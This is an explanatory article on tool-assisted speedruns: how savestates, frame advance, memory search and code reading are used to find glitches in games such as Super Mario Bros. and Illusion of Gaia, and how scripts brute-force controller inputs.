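# Tool-assisted speedruns and brute-force search over controller inputs

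## What a tool-assisted speedrun is and how its tools developed

A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is a sequence of controller inputs that completes a video game as fast as possible when a machine plays it back. Its author builds the sequence slowly, usually in an emulator (a program that reproduces a games console in software), with tools that pause the game, undo mistakes and show what is in its memory. By contrast, a person plays a real-time speedrun live, without tools. TAS makers and real-time runners share routes and tricks but compete separately, as on TASVideos, the website that has published tool-assisted runs since 2003 and compares them only with each other.

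### The input file

The author produces a file that lists the buttons the player holds down on each frame, which is one step of the game's clock. The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), the console on which much of this history takes place, runs at about 60.1 frames a second, so a seven-minute run takes roughly 25,000 rows. TASVideos compares the file to the paper roll of a player piano, with button presses in place of notes. The community also calls it a movie, which is slightly misleading because the file holds no pictures. To watch the run, a viewer loads the file into an emulator, which runs the whole game again from the start.

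Replay of this kind needs a deterministic machine, one that always gives the same result from the same starting state and the same inputs. Many old consoles qualify more or less by accident because, as Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* explains, they contain no outside source of randomness. A game that looks random takes its numbers from a fixed calculation, so only the player's inputs and their timing differ between playthroughs. If the player presses the same buttons at the same times after power-on, every enemy appears in the same place.

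### Making one jump

Suppose Mario has to jump onto a ledge and run to a door. (The frame numbers here are invented.) Shortly before the ledge, the author makes a savestate, a copy of the emulated machine's complete state that the emulator can restore at any time. The author then switches to frame advance, in which the emulator computes one frame and pauses until the author chooses the buttons for the next, so reflexes no longer matter. The author presses jump on frame 1,000, plays on, and Mario reaches the door on frame 1,090.

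That number is useful only in comparison with others, so the author reloads the savestate and repeats the same inputs, but presses jump on frame 1,001. Mario clips the side of the ledge and loses his speed. The author reloads again and presses jump on frame 999. This time Mario reaches the door on frame 1,089, so the author keeps this branch and discards the other two. The next attempt starts from the better branch and changes something else, perhaps the frame on which the author releases the jump button, since a shorter press gives a lower jump. Sometimes two branches reach the door on the same frame. The author then checks the game's memory, because Mario may be running slightly faster in one branch, which will save time in the next room.

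Re-recording means loading a savestate and replacing the inputs that followed it, and most emulators with TAS tools count how often this happens. This rerecord count is a poor measure of effort. *Submission #10211* (HappyLee, 2026) lists 70,432 rerecords for a run of 27,926 frames, or about two and a half per frame. The same author's *Submission #10180* (2026) lists only 7,991 for 24,429 frames, although HappyLee had worked on that category since 2008. A script that tries inputs automatically can raise the count without further work by its author. Other tools keep no count, so there is no rerecord figure for almostmatt1's TAS of *Doom II*, which took hundreds of hours over 14 months.

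Changing the middle of a run can break the inputs that come after it. If Mario reaches the door one frame sooner, the game may draw a different random number in the next room, and an enemy that used to walk left now walks right. The old inputs for that room are a fixed list and don't adjust, so Mario runs into the enemy. In this failure, called a desync, the inputs continue but the game states no longer match the ones they were written for. An emulator can also cause a desync if its savestates leave out part of the machine or if a new version behaves a little differently from the old one. Linux Journal compares a desync to a piano roll that tears while the mechanism keeps turning. At a charity event in 2014, a replay device was feeding a file for the shooter *Gradius* to a real console. The file desynced after about a minute, and the ship flew into a volcano.

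### From Doom to TASVideos

The 1993 shooter *Doom* could record a player's inputs to a file from the beginning. These recordings, called demos, hold only the state of the controls at each step of the game's clock, according to Doom Wiki's *Demo*, so they are far smaller than video and anyone with the game can replay them. Players swapped demos and competed with them, and they argued about tools early on. In May 1996 a run through all of *Doom II* on its hardest setting drew wide attention, but by the end of that year the community had judged it a cheat. According to Doom Wiki's *30nm6520*, people objected that the player had slowed the game down and joined separate segments together, though the player never publicly admitted it. Within three years others were openly doing both.

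The release of *Doom*'s source code on 23 December 1997 made it possible, with a small modification, to join recordings at the boundaries between levels. Before then, according to Speed Demos Archive's *DdQ Doom*, nobody on that project knew how to connect several demos. The project's run through *Ultimate Doom*, in 19 minutes 41 seconds, followed on 3 May 1998. Andy Kempling also released a modified *Doom* that let players record in slow motion and over several sessions. In June 1999 Esko Koskimaa, Peo Sjöblom and Yonatan Donner opened a site for the resulting recordings under the name "Tools-Assisted Speedruns".

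DSDA, an archive of *Doom* speedruns, lists a run by Donner that finishes the first episode in 4:28, dated 13 June 1999 and marked TAS. It also lists a string of demos from that July by the three founders and others, most of them made with an engine called TASDooM. In December 2020 almostmatt1 finished a TAS of the same episode at the same difficulty, built frame by frame, in 3:23, about a quarter less. Better tools explain only part of the improvement, because players had also spent 21 years learning the game. Brute-force search has since become a standard feature of *Doom* tools. In a guide with a note from March 2023, almostmatt1 (2020) reports that the engine DSDA-Doom now includes it.

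Console players came to the idea in a different way. On 26 November 2003, according to TASVideos, the Finnish programmer Joel Yliluoma, known as Bisqwit, found a blurry video online of a Japanese player called Morimoto finishing *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 11 minutes, without dying and while collecting 99 lives. The title described it as a "time attack video". A casual viewer could not tell from the picture that it came from an emulator, and the accompanying links led to pages in Japanese. Morimoto had used Famtasia, an NES emulator with savestates and re-recording, to go back and redo any passage he didn't like.

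Real-time speedrunners were furious. According to Linux Journal, they saw the video as being like a doped athlete at the Olympics. The complaint was partly fair, because viewers had no reason to think the video showed anything other than a live performance, and as a live performance it would have been a fraud. But the dispute was more about how the video was labelled than how it was made. Bisqwit responded by putting disclaimers on the videos he published and registering on other sites' forums to correct what people were saying about them. Some established speedrunners still held the Morimoto affair against the TAS community when its members applied to appear at the 2014 charity marathon.

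Bisqwit's site, NESvideos, opened around 6 December 2003. TASVideos dates the first run from an outside contributor, *Ghosts 'n Goblins* by a player called Arc, to 15 January 2004. The runs went by various names at first, mostly "timeattacks" after Morimoto's title. In TASVideos' *This site makes me feel old*, a long-standing member remembers that this name could be confused with the time-attack modes of racing games, and that *Doom* players already had a term for such runs. NESvideos, which by then had runs for many other consoles, became TASVideos on 26 November 2006.

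Volunteers made most of the tools of those years by adding re-recording to existing emulators: Gens for the Sega Genesis in May 2004, Snes9x for the Super Nintendo by July 2004, and Mupen64 for the Nintendo 64 in 2005. According to TASVideos, the first such version of VisualBoyAdvance, an emulator for the Game Boy family, appeared in January 2005 but did not reliably keep files in sync, so another programmer largely rewrote it by March. Several NES versions competed until August 2008, when FCEUX combined their features. The community also embedded Lua, a small programming language, in its emulators. Lua scripts can read the game's memory, press buttons and load savestates automatically.

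The way authors make tool-assisted speedruns changed in 2012. BizHawk, which TASVideos calls the first emulator that its developers wrote from scratch with TAS features in mind, appeared on 3 March, and its input editor, TAStudio, grew out of it. TASVideos added FCEUX 2.2.0, which has a comparable TAS Editor, to its list of accepted tools on 27 November. Both are piano-roll editors, which show the input file as a grid with a row for each frame and a column for each button. The author can click on a single cell thousands of frames back, and the emulator restores a stored state from before that frame and recomputes the game from there. Earlier re-recording had mostly meant playing on from a savestate and overwriting the later inputs. A piano-roll editor keeps those inputs in place, so the author can see at once whether they still work.

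### PC games and libTAS

Tools for PC games took longer to develop because a PC is not deterministic. The operating system runs many programs at once, operations take varying amounts of time, and games read the date, random bytes and much else from the system. Hourglass, an early framework for Windows, led to a first published run in November 2011. Its successor in practice is libTAS, which works on Linux. The first libTAS run was submitted on 16 September 2018, and TASVideos published its first libTAS run, *Shovel Knight* in under 40 minutes, on 8 October.

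libTAS is not an emulator. The game runs directly on the computer, but a library loads ahead of the system's own libraries and intercepts the game's calls to them. When the game asks for the time, it gets the reading of an artificial clock that normally advances by exactly one frame length per frame, however long the computation really took. Requests for random bytes receive the output of a fixed generator. Fresh memory, which on a normal PC may contain leftovers that a careless game then uses, comes filled with zeros. There is not even a natural frame to count, because each game has its own internal loop, so the tool treats a frame as finished whenever the game draws to its window. To make a savestate, it suspends every thread of the game (the strands of a program that run side by side), notes how far the game has read in each open file, and copies the memory.

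Threads also limit the method because their order of execution can change from one run to the next, and by its own account libTAS cannot really fix this. For games that use the Unity engine, it makes the threads that load data take turns. For other games, the author has to rely on the order staying the same. libTAS is still being developed, and its *What's new in v1.4.8* (2026) announced small fixes and more accurate full-speed playback in May 2026.

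### How one run replaces another

By its twentieth anniversary in December 2023, TASVideos had received more than 8,000 submissions from over 1,000 authors and published more than 5,000 of them. The pace has held up since. *Load State*, a series of monthly reviews, reports fifty publications in May 2025 (ikuyo, 2026).

A speed-oriented submission to TASVideos has to begin at the start of the game, from either power-on or the saved data of an earlier playthrough, and reach an ending. Starting from saved data puts it in a separate category. TASVideos times the run from power-on to the last input needed to reach the ending. Before considering quality, a judge, who is an experienced member of the site, replays the file. The file must sync for more than one user, which TASVideos calls the "biggest unbreakable rule". Replaying the file also exposes most cheating, because a file made on an altered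 game fails on an unaltered copy, and trimming the video doesn't change the file's length.

Next the judge compares the run with every known record, including those set in live play, and looks for places where it wastes time. The submission stays in the queue for at least 72 hours so that others can comment. A judge who finds a substantial improvement may become a co-author, in which case TASVideos has someone else judge the run. The run must match or beat the known records and be hard to improve, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Publication therefore means that several knowledgeable people failed to find an obvious improvement, though they haven't proved that the run can't be improved.

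A faster run then replaces, or "obsoletes," the old one, provided that the improvement comes from better play. Judges disregard time saved by shorter text in another language version and time lost to lag that a more accurate emulator adds, so a better run can have a longer file. A slower run even beats a faster one that exploited a known fault in the emulator.

*Submission #10211*, from 14 February 2026, shows how small an accepted improvement can be. It is a run of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* in 7:44.668 and depends on arbitrary code execution, a type of glitch that makes the console run player-controlled data as program code. In March 2025, LuigiSidekick accidentally crashed the game in its last level. Simplistic6502 confirmed that the crash was exploitable, threecreepio worked out how to use it, and web2000 made the first complete run. HappyLee then found a way to save nine frames,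 about 0.15 seconds, in the final room, and the judge accepted the new file because of that improvement. A month earlier, MarioSonicTASER (2026) had submitted a run of a sped-up modification of *Super Mario Bros.* in *Submission #10157*, but the judge rejected it because the site already had a faster one.

Some games have been studied less thoroughly. A 2026 run of the Game Boy Color version of *Rayman 2* lasts 18 minutes. TASVideos reports that it beat its predecessor by seven and a half minutes thanks to newly found skips.

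### The optimization problem

Behind all of this is a problem that fits in a few symbols. Let $S$ be the set of possible states of the machine, $A$ the set of button combinations, and $f$ the function that takes a state and a combination to the state one frame later. Determinism is what makes $f$ a function. Let $s_0$ be the state at power-on and $G$ the set of states from which the game reaches its ending with no further input. The task is to find the smallest number of frames $T$ for which some inputs $a_1, \dots, a_T$, with

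$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t),$$

lead to a state $s_T$ in $G$.

The choice of $G$ matters because an author can sometimes shorten the input file by stopping early and letting the game reach its ending on its own, or keep pressing buttons to reach the ending sooner. TASVideos permits either. Some runs minimize a different clock. *Sonic the Hedgehog* runs use the game's own timer, because the fastest run in real time would include long waits to lower the score that the game counts up after each level.

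A single NES controller has eight buttons, which gives 256 combinations per frame and about $10^{67{,}000}$ possible sequences over 27,926 frames, far too many to try. Nor can an author simply perfect each level separately and join the results. In *Submission #10180*, a run of *Super Mario Bros.* in which Mario may never use the run button, HappyLee and the co-author Mars608 gained 21 frames on the 2007 record in each of three levels, lost 21 in a fourth to unlucky enemy behaviour, and gained one net frame in the last, for a total gain of 43. Under the game's frame rule, a new level can begin only once every 21 frames, so a gain too small to reach the previous opportunity is lost. The enemy behaviour in the fourth level depends on a random-number calculation that has been running since power-on, so saving frames in one place can spoil a later one.

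A person directs this optimizer by choosing the goal, where to place a savestate, which variations to try from it, and which quantity to use when comparing two branches. The emulator computes the result of each choice. The preference for speed was also a human choice. In TASVideos' *Link to the origin of our new Tool-Assisted Spaghetti mascot*, Bisqwit writes that he founded the site to show entertaining superhuman play, and that it came to focus on speed because times, unlike entertainment, can be ranked without dispute.

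## Reading the game's memory and code to find glitches

When two branches look equal on screen, TAS authors compare the positions, speeds and timers in the game's memory. For some games, they can also read the code that changes those values.

### Searching memory

A console's memory is a long row of numbered addresses, each holding one byte, a number from 0 to 255. The NES has 2,048 of them for working data, and no label marks the one with Mario's position. An author finds it by elimination, with a tool called RAM Search. In the example that TASVideos gives, from *Super Mario Bros.*, the search goes roughly like this:

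1. The author pauses the game and resets the search, which records the value at every address.
2. Mario stands still for a few frames. The author keeps only the addresses whose values stayed equal, which removes timers and animation counters.
3. Mario moves, and the author keeps only the addresses whose values changed.
4. The author repeats both tests until few addresses remain, then watches those during play.

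About 20 bytes remain in this example, and the right one is easy to spot because its value changes with Mario's position. Moving right usually increases that value, so TASVideos suggests a stricter, quicker test that keeps only the values that went up and has the tool repeat the search on every frame.

Several things can mislead the author. A byte wraps from 255 to 0, so the value sometimes drops while Mario moves right. Leftward speeds are negative, and a byte stores negative numbers by counting down from 256, so a leftward speed of 16 reads as 240. The address may also hold a copy made for drawing the picture, which can lag behind the real value. In more recent games the data often moves to a new address with each level, so the author has to find a pointer, which holds the data's current address.

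A level is thousands of pixels wide, too many for one byte to count, so *Super Mario Bros.* stores Mario's horizontal position in three. They are at the hexadecimal addresses 6D, 86 and 400, according to a player quoted in the forum thread *Viewing subpixels without practice ROM or Sockfolder hack?*. The byte at 6D counts stretches of 256 pixels, the byte at 86 counts single pixels, and the byte at 400 holds the subpixel, a fraction of a pixel that the game never draws. If the three bytes are 12, 141 and 112, Mario is 12 × 256 + 141 = 3,213 pixels into the level, plus 112/256 of a pixel. The TASVideos guide mistakenly swaps the addresses 86 and 400.

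An author can infer how the subpixel changes from how the pixel position changes. If Mario repeatedly advances by 1, 1, 1 and then 2 pixels, he is moving 1.25 pixels a frame, so the subpixel byte is probably rising by 64 each frame. *Subpixel positioning*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, recommends searching for such patterns.

TASVideos' *Speed & Pixel Position Mechanics* explains that the subpixel byte in *Super Mario Bros. 3* counts 256ths of a pixel but changes only in steps of 16, so the real unit is a sixteenth of a pixel. Speed uses the same unit, so a speed of 40 means 2.5 pixels per frame. Even with the correct speed address, the value can differ from Mario's actual movement. When he runs downhill, he moves three sixteenths of a pixel more per frame than his speed value indicates, and noticing this requires watching his position as well.

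### A wall jump that the screen hides

*Super Mario World*, on the Super Nintendo, also measures speed in sixteenths of a pixel per frame. On each frame the game moves Mario by his full speed and then checks whether he overlaps a block. He never occupies the points in between, so he can be outside a wall on one frame and well inside it on the next. The game normally pushes him out again, but if he first gets more than two pixels (32 sixteenths) into the wall, he can jump a second time off its side.

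Suppose the wall's edge is at pixel 2,285, or 36,560 sixteenths of a pixel, and Mario approaches it from the right at a speed of 35. The first attempt below uses the starting position from *Corner Clipping* (2014), a post on a blog about the game's mechanics, with an arithmetic error in the post corrected. The second attempt starts two sixteenths of a pixel further right.

| Frame | First attempt (sixteenths) | Pixel | Second attempt (sixteenths) | Pixel |
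|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,701 | 2,293 | 36,703 | 2,293 |
| 1 | 36,666 | 2,291 | 36,668 | 2,291 |
| 2 | 36,631 | 2,289 | 36,633 | 2,289 |
| 3 | 36,596 | 2,287 | 36,598 | 2,287 |
| 4 | 36,561 | 2,285 | 36,563 | 2,285 |
| 5 | 36,526 | 2,282 | 36,528 | 2,283 |

Mario has to land at a position below 36,528. The first attempt puts him at 36,526, and he can jump off the wall. The second leaves him exactly two pixels deep in the wall, but he needs to be more than two, so the game pushes him out. His pixel positions in the two attempts are the same for five frames, and by the time they differ it is too late to change the outcome.

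At this speed Mario's last position outside the wall can be any of 35 values, and only three of them work. A corner clip, in which he passes all the way through a block, requires a more exact position. He has to hit the block's corner and get more than three pixels in, which takes a speed of at least 49, his maximum running speed, so only one alignment in 49 works. Once he is that deep, the game no longer treats him as touching the block's side, and if he came from the right it pushes him forward instead of back.

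Authors rarely do these sums by hand. *Corner Clipping* recommends a Lua script that checks the alignment on every frame. If the alignment is wrong, the author has to correct it before Mario reaches the wall. For a similar trick in *Super Mario Bros.*, TASVideos advises pressing left for one frame while running right, which lowers the subpixel by one unit, and repeating this until a jump at the wall leaves Mario partly inside it.

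### From memory to code

Watching memory shows that a value changed, but not why. The reason is in the game's program, which the cartridge stores as machine code, the numbers that the processor executes. A disassembly translates these numbers into assembly language, one line per instruction. Software can do the translation, but people have to work out what each part is for and add names and comments. A decompilation rebuilds the program in a language such as C, in which one readable line can stand for many instructions.

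Quite a few glitches happen because the game reads a value left over from something else. *Super Mario Bros.* stores a single value for where the pipes on the current screen lead, and updates it as the screen scrolls. TASVideos explains that if Mario gets further to the right on the screen than normal, he can enter a pipe before the update. In level 4-2, an ordinary pipe then takes him to the warp room because the value is still the destination of a hidden vine.

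In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, enemies and items share one byte for the type of block beneath them. When Mario hits a block from below, the game puts a special value in that byte, and a Goomba standing on the block reads the value and dies. Some enemies read the byte without setting it first, so they react to whatever the last object left in it. Mario can therefore kill a flying enemy by hitting a block under a mushroom somewhere else. The value can also survive into another level, which TASVideos says can be used to beat one of the bosses faster.

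### Super Mario 64

Players of *Super Mario 64* made a lot of progress with memory tools. Scott Buchanan, known as pannenkoek2012, and Tyler Kehne belong to a group that tries to finish the game while pressing the A button as few times as possible. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Tool-Assisted Speedrunning Reveals The Inner-Life Of Video Games*, Buchanan describes a video in which Mario dived to grab a walking bomb, and the bomb vanished and reappeared nearby. Several players tried to recreate the scene without knowing which details mattered.

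The cause was another leftover value. The game keeps the position of the object in Mario's hands and uses it when he lets go. If he grabs something and bumps his head on the same frame, he drops it before the game has updated that position, so the object appears wherever he last held one. The group now does this on purpose. Buchanan first reproduces a new glitch in an input file, and Kehne then looks for the code responsible.

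Kehne found a bigger glitch by studying how the game works. The game uses Mario's full position to place him in the level, but keeps only 16 bits of each coordinate when it checks for ground beneath him. The check therefore treats two positions 65,536 units apart as the same. If Mario moves fast enough to get that far outside the level, the game detects the ordinary floor and lets him stand there, even though no floor is visible. Players call these invisible copies of the level parallel universes. Mario can reach that speed because the programmers capped his forward speed but not his backward speed.

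STROOP, short for *SuperMario64 Technical Runtime Observer and Object Processor*, connects to a running emulator and displays Mario's variables, the camera, the objects in the level and an overhead map in real time. Users can also change these values to test an idea, although Buchanan's group never does so in an actual run. TASVideos described STROOP as a work in progress in January 2019, before the game's decompilation became public, so players evidently knew many of the important addresses without the decompiled code.

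The decompilation's repository dates from 8 June 2019, according to the software index ecosyste.ms, and the first files in a mirror of it, *Super Mario 64* (2019), are dated 24 August. The project's main page, *Super Mario 64*, lists full decompilations of four versions: the original Japanese, the American, the European, and a later Japanese edition known as Shindou. Anyone who owns a copy of the game can supply the missing graphics and other assets, compile the source, and check the result against the original by comparing their SHA-1 hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. If the hashes match, the two programs are identical byte for byte, so the C code describes what the cartridge does. The names and comments could still be wrong, since volunteers had to supply them, and the main page still lists that work as unfinished.

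With the source code, a player can read the condition that limits Mario's speed instead of inferring it from hundreds of trials. Programmers can also compile the game to run without an emulator. branpk's *Wafel*, a TAS editor for this one game, loads the compiled game as a library on a Windows PC, although it still needs an unaltered copy of the original. Wafel displays the game's variables and lets an author move backward and forward through a run without making savestates. Scripts can use the names in the source code, so a script can compare `gCurrLevelNum` with `LEVEL_BOWSER_1` instead of reading a byte at some address. FramePerfection's *Super Mario 64 bruteforcers*, a set of separate search programs, is based on the same source.

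### Illusion of Gaia in 17 minutes

In the Super Nintendo adventure *Illusion of Gaia*, a flaw in the way the game saves data lets players skip almost the whole journey. *Beating Illusion of Gaia in 17 Minutes* presents a TAS that takes 16:48 from power-on to the last input. The human record at the time of writing was 1:18:09, by solarcell007, but live runners time from selecting "Start Journey" to the last hit on the final boss. Timed that way, the TAS takes 16:27, so it is nearly five times as fast.

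The route depends on Red Jewels, which the hero, Will, collects for a character called Jeweler Gem. Fifty of them unlock a secret warp. The author duplicates the jewels by corrupting the saved data, so Will gets all fifty without leaving the first town.

Each of the three save slots takes up 512 bytes and ends with a checksum, a number that the game computes from the rest of the data in order to detect damage. If the data consists of 16-bit words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the two halves of the checksum are

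$$C_1 = c + w_1 + \dots + w_n \pmod{2^{16}}, \qquad C_2 = d \oplus w_1 \oplus \dots \oplus w_n,$$

where $c$ and $d$ are fixed constants and $\oplus$ (XOR) records, for each bit position, whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Both halves have the same weakness. If a 1 in one word changes places with a 0 in the same position of another word, neither $C_1$ nor $C_2$ changes.

The author swaps bits in this way by resetting the console in the middle of a save. The game writes a slot from beginning to end, one word at a time, so after a reset the slot holds new data up to some point and old data after it. For the first duplication, Will takes a jewel from a basement, moves it to the last place in his inventory and saves normally. He then moves the jewel to the first place and saves again, and the author resets the console just after the game writes that place. The slot now contains the jewel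 twice, once from each save. Its checksum is wrong, so the menu treats the slot as empty.

The author then starts copying a clean save over the slot and resets again as soon as the copy has cleared the flag showing that Will took the jewel from the basement.

| State of the save slot | Basement flag | First inventory place | Last inventory place | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the normal save | 1 | 0 | 1 | valid |
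| After the interrupted save | 1 | 1 | 1 | invalid |
| After the interrupted copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | valid |

In effect, the flag's 1 has moved into the inventory, where 1 stands for a Red Jewel. Will now has two jewels, and because the flag is clear, he can go back to the basement for another.

Later rounds yield more. Will sends his jewels to Jeweler Gem and saves, and the console resets after the game has written the new delivery count but before it has written the emptied inventory. The save then counts the jewels as delivered, but Will still has them. The higher count would make the checksum fail, so the author clears a flag of equal value. An introductory scene at one house sets a bit that matches 10 deliveries, and a scene at a cave sets one that matches 20. After six swaps, 14 resets and eight trips round the town, Will has his 50 jewels. Skipping one scene that lasts only a few frames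 saves about half a minute, because its flag would make the checksum fail unless Will made an extra trip at the start.

The warp leads to Jeweler Gem's mansion, and the mansion's front door leads to the last floor of the final tower. Will is supposed to have six Mystic Statues by this point, but the game doesn't check. He then fights the last boss with so little health that any hit would kill him. Another exploit, which runs arbitrary code, could skip the boss and the credits, but the author left it out because setting it up takes a long detour.

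Live runners can't simply adopt this route because each reset has to fall between two particular writes within a single frame, which the author considers too precise for a person. Most of the one-hour difference between the two records therefore comes from the corrupted saves, and very little from better movement.

### Ruling glitches out and setting targets

The author credits Raeven0 with discovering the bit swap. Ordinary play would almost never produce it, because it takes two well-placed resets in a row, but anyone who knows the checksum formula can see which bits can be swapped. Reading the code can also show that a glitch players hope for is impossible.

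*Submission #5862* (MrWint, 2018) describes a run of *Super Mario Bros.* without warps, for which MrWint built a simplified model of Mario's movement from Doppelganger's disassembly of the game. At the end of most levels, Mario slides down a flagpole and walks into a castle. The slide ends at once if his vertical position, counted downward from the top of the screen, is 162 or more, which puts him partly inside the block at the base of the pole. MrWint suspects that this condition is left over from an earlier design. The walk ends when Mario collides with something on his right, normally a solid part of the castle. At 165 or more, he collides with the base block instead and skips both the slide and the walk.

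According to MrWint, no jump from in front of the pole reaches it at 165, because the heights that Mario passes through don't line up. A program could settle this, since a jump from a standing position has only a limited number of possible arcs, but the submission states the result without listing them. The claim covers only unaided jumps. Mario can still reach the right height by bouncing off an enemy or by clipping into the ground and jumping from lower down. He can also scroll the screen so that he collides with a block at its opposite edge. An author who knows this can look for one of these methods instead of spending days adjusting the jump.

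Nobody has established what caused a suspected glitch in *Super Mario 64*, in which a streamer's Mario suddenly shot up to a higher part of a level. Buchanan found that changing one bit of Mario's height from 1 to 0 at that moment produces exactly the same movement. He offered $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce it by playing, and months later, when Rock Paper Shotgun reported the story, no one had. Many players suspect a faulty cartridge or a stray particle striking the hardware. The matching movement makes a hardware cause plausible, but to prove that no sequence of inputs could have the same effect, somebody would have to rule out every way the code can change Mario's height.

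Even when a glitch is possible, a search program needs exact conditions to test for. In level 1-3, MrWint found that Mario can bounce off an enemy and clip into the floor after only two of the possible standing jumps, those with the A button held for 15 or 22 frames. In level 3-3, Mario can clip into the floor from a falling platform if the platform's vertical subpixel is between 117 and 182 (out of 256) when it appears. The platform inherits this value from the last enemy that used the same place in memory, so MrWint has Mario shoot a flying Koopa just as it leaves the screen, which leaves a value of 153. With such numbers, a program can check the values in memory after a few frames and discard every attempt that misses, instead of playing to the end of the level to test whether a change near the start helped.

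## Scripts that try inputs automatically

A program can take over changing inputs and comparing results if it has a savestate to return to and an exact condition to test. It can test only a limited number of sequences, and the NES allows 256 button combinations per frame, which makes $256^n$ possible sequences for $n$ frames. The table assumes a program that tests 2 million sequences a second, which is far faster than scripts in an emulator usually run.

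| Frames | Sequences | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 million | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 36 minutes |
| 5 | 1.1 trillion | 6 days |
| 6 | 281 trillion | 4.5 years |
| 7 | 72,000 trillion | 1,100 years |

Six frames are a tenth of a second of play. A computer 256 times as fast could search one more frame in the same computing time.

In *Lua Brute Force Bot*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, BadPotato proposed starting a PlayStation game at power-on and trying every combination of buttons until one sequence finished the game. This would find the fastest possible run, but it would take far too long. marzojr calculated that a controller with 16 buttons allows about $10^{289}$ sequences in a single second of play, and that trying them all would take more than $10^{272}$ years at a billion sequences a second. Anyone writing a practical script therefore has to choose a tiny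 fraction of the sequences to try.

### Making the set smaller

Many button combinations are useless in ordinary play. Excluding Start, Select and opposite directions pressed together leaves 36 of the 256, and the imaginary program above could then try every seven-frame sequence in 11 hours. If only the jump button matters, there are $2^{30}$ possible sequences over 30 frames, or about a billion, and the program could try them all in nine minutes. Real scripts can be much slower. In *Programming a brute-force bot (that's useful for a TAS)*, Bisqwit guessed that his bot made about twenty attempts a second. At that rate, the same billion sequences would take 1.7 years.

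Most of these sequences tap the button over and over, which is no way to make Mario jump. The author can exclude them by limiting how often the button changes. If it goes down once and comes up once, the script only has to choose two frames out of 30:

$$\binom{30}{2} = \frac{30 \times 29}{2} = 435.$$

A script can search longer stretches of input if it limits how many times a button is pressed or released. Over 60 frames, one button has about $10^{18}$ possible sequences, but only 1,770 of them have exactly one press and one release. Two presses and two releases over 30 frames give 27,405 cases. For a fixed number of changes $k$, the count over $n$ frames grows roughly as $n^k/k!$ instead of $2^n$.

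The script can also end an attempt early. If Mario falls into a pit on frame 10, every sequence with the same first ten frames fails too, so the script can skip them all. Bisqwit's bot for *Rockman* (*Mega Man* outside Japan) searches for inputs that make an enemy drop a weapon refill. It reloads the savestate if Rockman falls or takes damage, if the enemy dies without dropping the right item, if the item lands out of reach, or if 50 frames pass.

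A thread called *Automatic input recreation* gives an idea of how much early rejection can save. It discusses rebuilding an input file from a video of the run. The program tries some buttons, compares the resulting picture with the video, and steps back if they differ. If every wrong input showed up in the very next picture, an NES run of 27,926 frames would need at most 256 trials per frame, or about 7 million altogether. But games often respond late. With $N$ frames, $b$ buttons and a delay of $d$ frames before a mistake becomes visible, the work grows as

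$$N \cdot 2^{bd}.$$

With eight buttons and a delay of four frames, the method requires 4.3 billion trials for each frame of the video. The conclusion in the thread was that this is probably too slow to be practical, though it is far easier than finding the shortest input for a game.

A search for a faster run has no video to compare with, so the author needs other reasons to reject a branch. A script can safely reject a branch that has already used as many frames as the best complete solution, since that branch can't beat it. Other reasons are a matter of judgment and can be wrong. As marzojr pointed out, a route that takes ten times as long over one stretch might let the player skip the rest of the level, and a script that discards slow starts would never find it. In the same thread, ntclark described a bot for the boxing game *Super Punch-Out!!* that uses rejection rules written for that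 game. Another player, juef, thought this kind of search suited boxing because fights are short and many button presses have no effect.

### A wall jump in 780 trials

Bobo the King's *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals*, which has a BizHawk version from August 2015, combines most of these restrictions. The user chooses a value in memory to maximize, minimize or bring to a certain number, and lists the button presses and releases with a range of frames for each. A range can depend on an earlier event, so that a release always comes a certain time after its press. The script tries every combination of timings within these ranges.

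Bobo the King uses a wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* as an example, pretending that nobody knows how to do one. Mario stands near a wall at the end of level 1-1. One byte in memory holds his vertical position, and its value falls as he rises. An ordinary running jump brings it down to 93, so a value below 93 means that Mario has jumped again off the wall.

A few test jumps are enough to set the ranges. Mario runs left from the start with B held. He jumps between frames 18 and 32, which gives 15 possibilities. The A button stays down for 18 to 30 frames, which gives 13, and goes down again on one of the four frames from 59 to 62, about when he reaches the wall. Altogether there are 15 × 13 × 4 = 780 trials. In simplified form, the script does this:

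```
make a savestate
best = 93

for press from 18 to 32:
    for release from press + 18 to press + 30:
        for second_press from 59 to 62:
            load the savestate
            for each of the next 90 frames:
                hold Left and B
                hold A between press and release,
                    and again from second_press onward
                advance one frame
            if Mario's vertical value < best:
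                best = Mario's vertical value
                remember these three timings

play back the best inputs
```

At normal game speed the trials would take about 20 minutes, but an emulator running at full speed can finish them in a minute or two. The best trial brings the value down to 13. Without the ranges, the A button alone would allow about $10^{27}$ sequences over 90 frames.

The script reads Mario's position only at the end of each trial, so it finds the timings that leave him highest on the last frame, which may not be the ones that produce the highest jump. If the user asks for any value below 93, the script checks on every frame and finds the quickest wall jump. After each success, it shortens all later trials to the new best time, since a longer trial could not improve on it.

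Each trial starts from the same savestate, although many begin with identical inputs. The player r57shell suggested making further savestates at the button events, which in this example would reduce the emulation from 70,200 frames to about 26,000. But this would help only if the emulator handled savestates quickly. The boxing bot made a new savestate before every input, and writing them to disk took so long that ntclark recommended replaying everything from a single one.

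The script couldn't handle another request from r57shell, who wanted to bring a character to a narrow range of positions by walking and jumping, so it could pass through a wall. Testing for the position was easy, because the user can replace the memory value with any calculation. But r57shell didn't know how many times to press left and right, and expected a search without that number to run for centuries.

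Bobo the King argued that the script would have helped with *Yoshi's Island*. NxCy and Baxter were well into their TAS of the game when players discovered wall jumps, and the two had to redo much of it. The script could perhaps have found the jump in minutes, but only if somebody had first suspected that it existed and guessed roughly when to press the buttons.

### Random inputs

Unlike the other methods, an exhaustive search that finishes without success proves that no sequence in its set works. A script that picks sequences at random can't prove this, because it repeats some and misses others. After as many picks as there are sequences, it will have missed about 37 percent of them. But random search doesn't require a set small enough to exhaust, so it can be the better choice when the set is huge and a fair share of its sequences work.

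BizHawk comes with a random search tool called Basic Bot. As Pokota explains in *Emuhawk Basic Bot?*, the user provides a savestate, a number of frames, the likelihood of pressing each button and up to four memory values to maximize. The bot looks for the best result but doesn't learn from its attempts. One user complained in *How can I use Basic Bot effectively?* that after hours and hundreds of thousands of attempts, the character still couldn't jump over a low wall.

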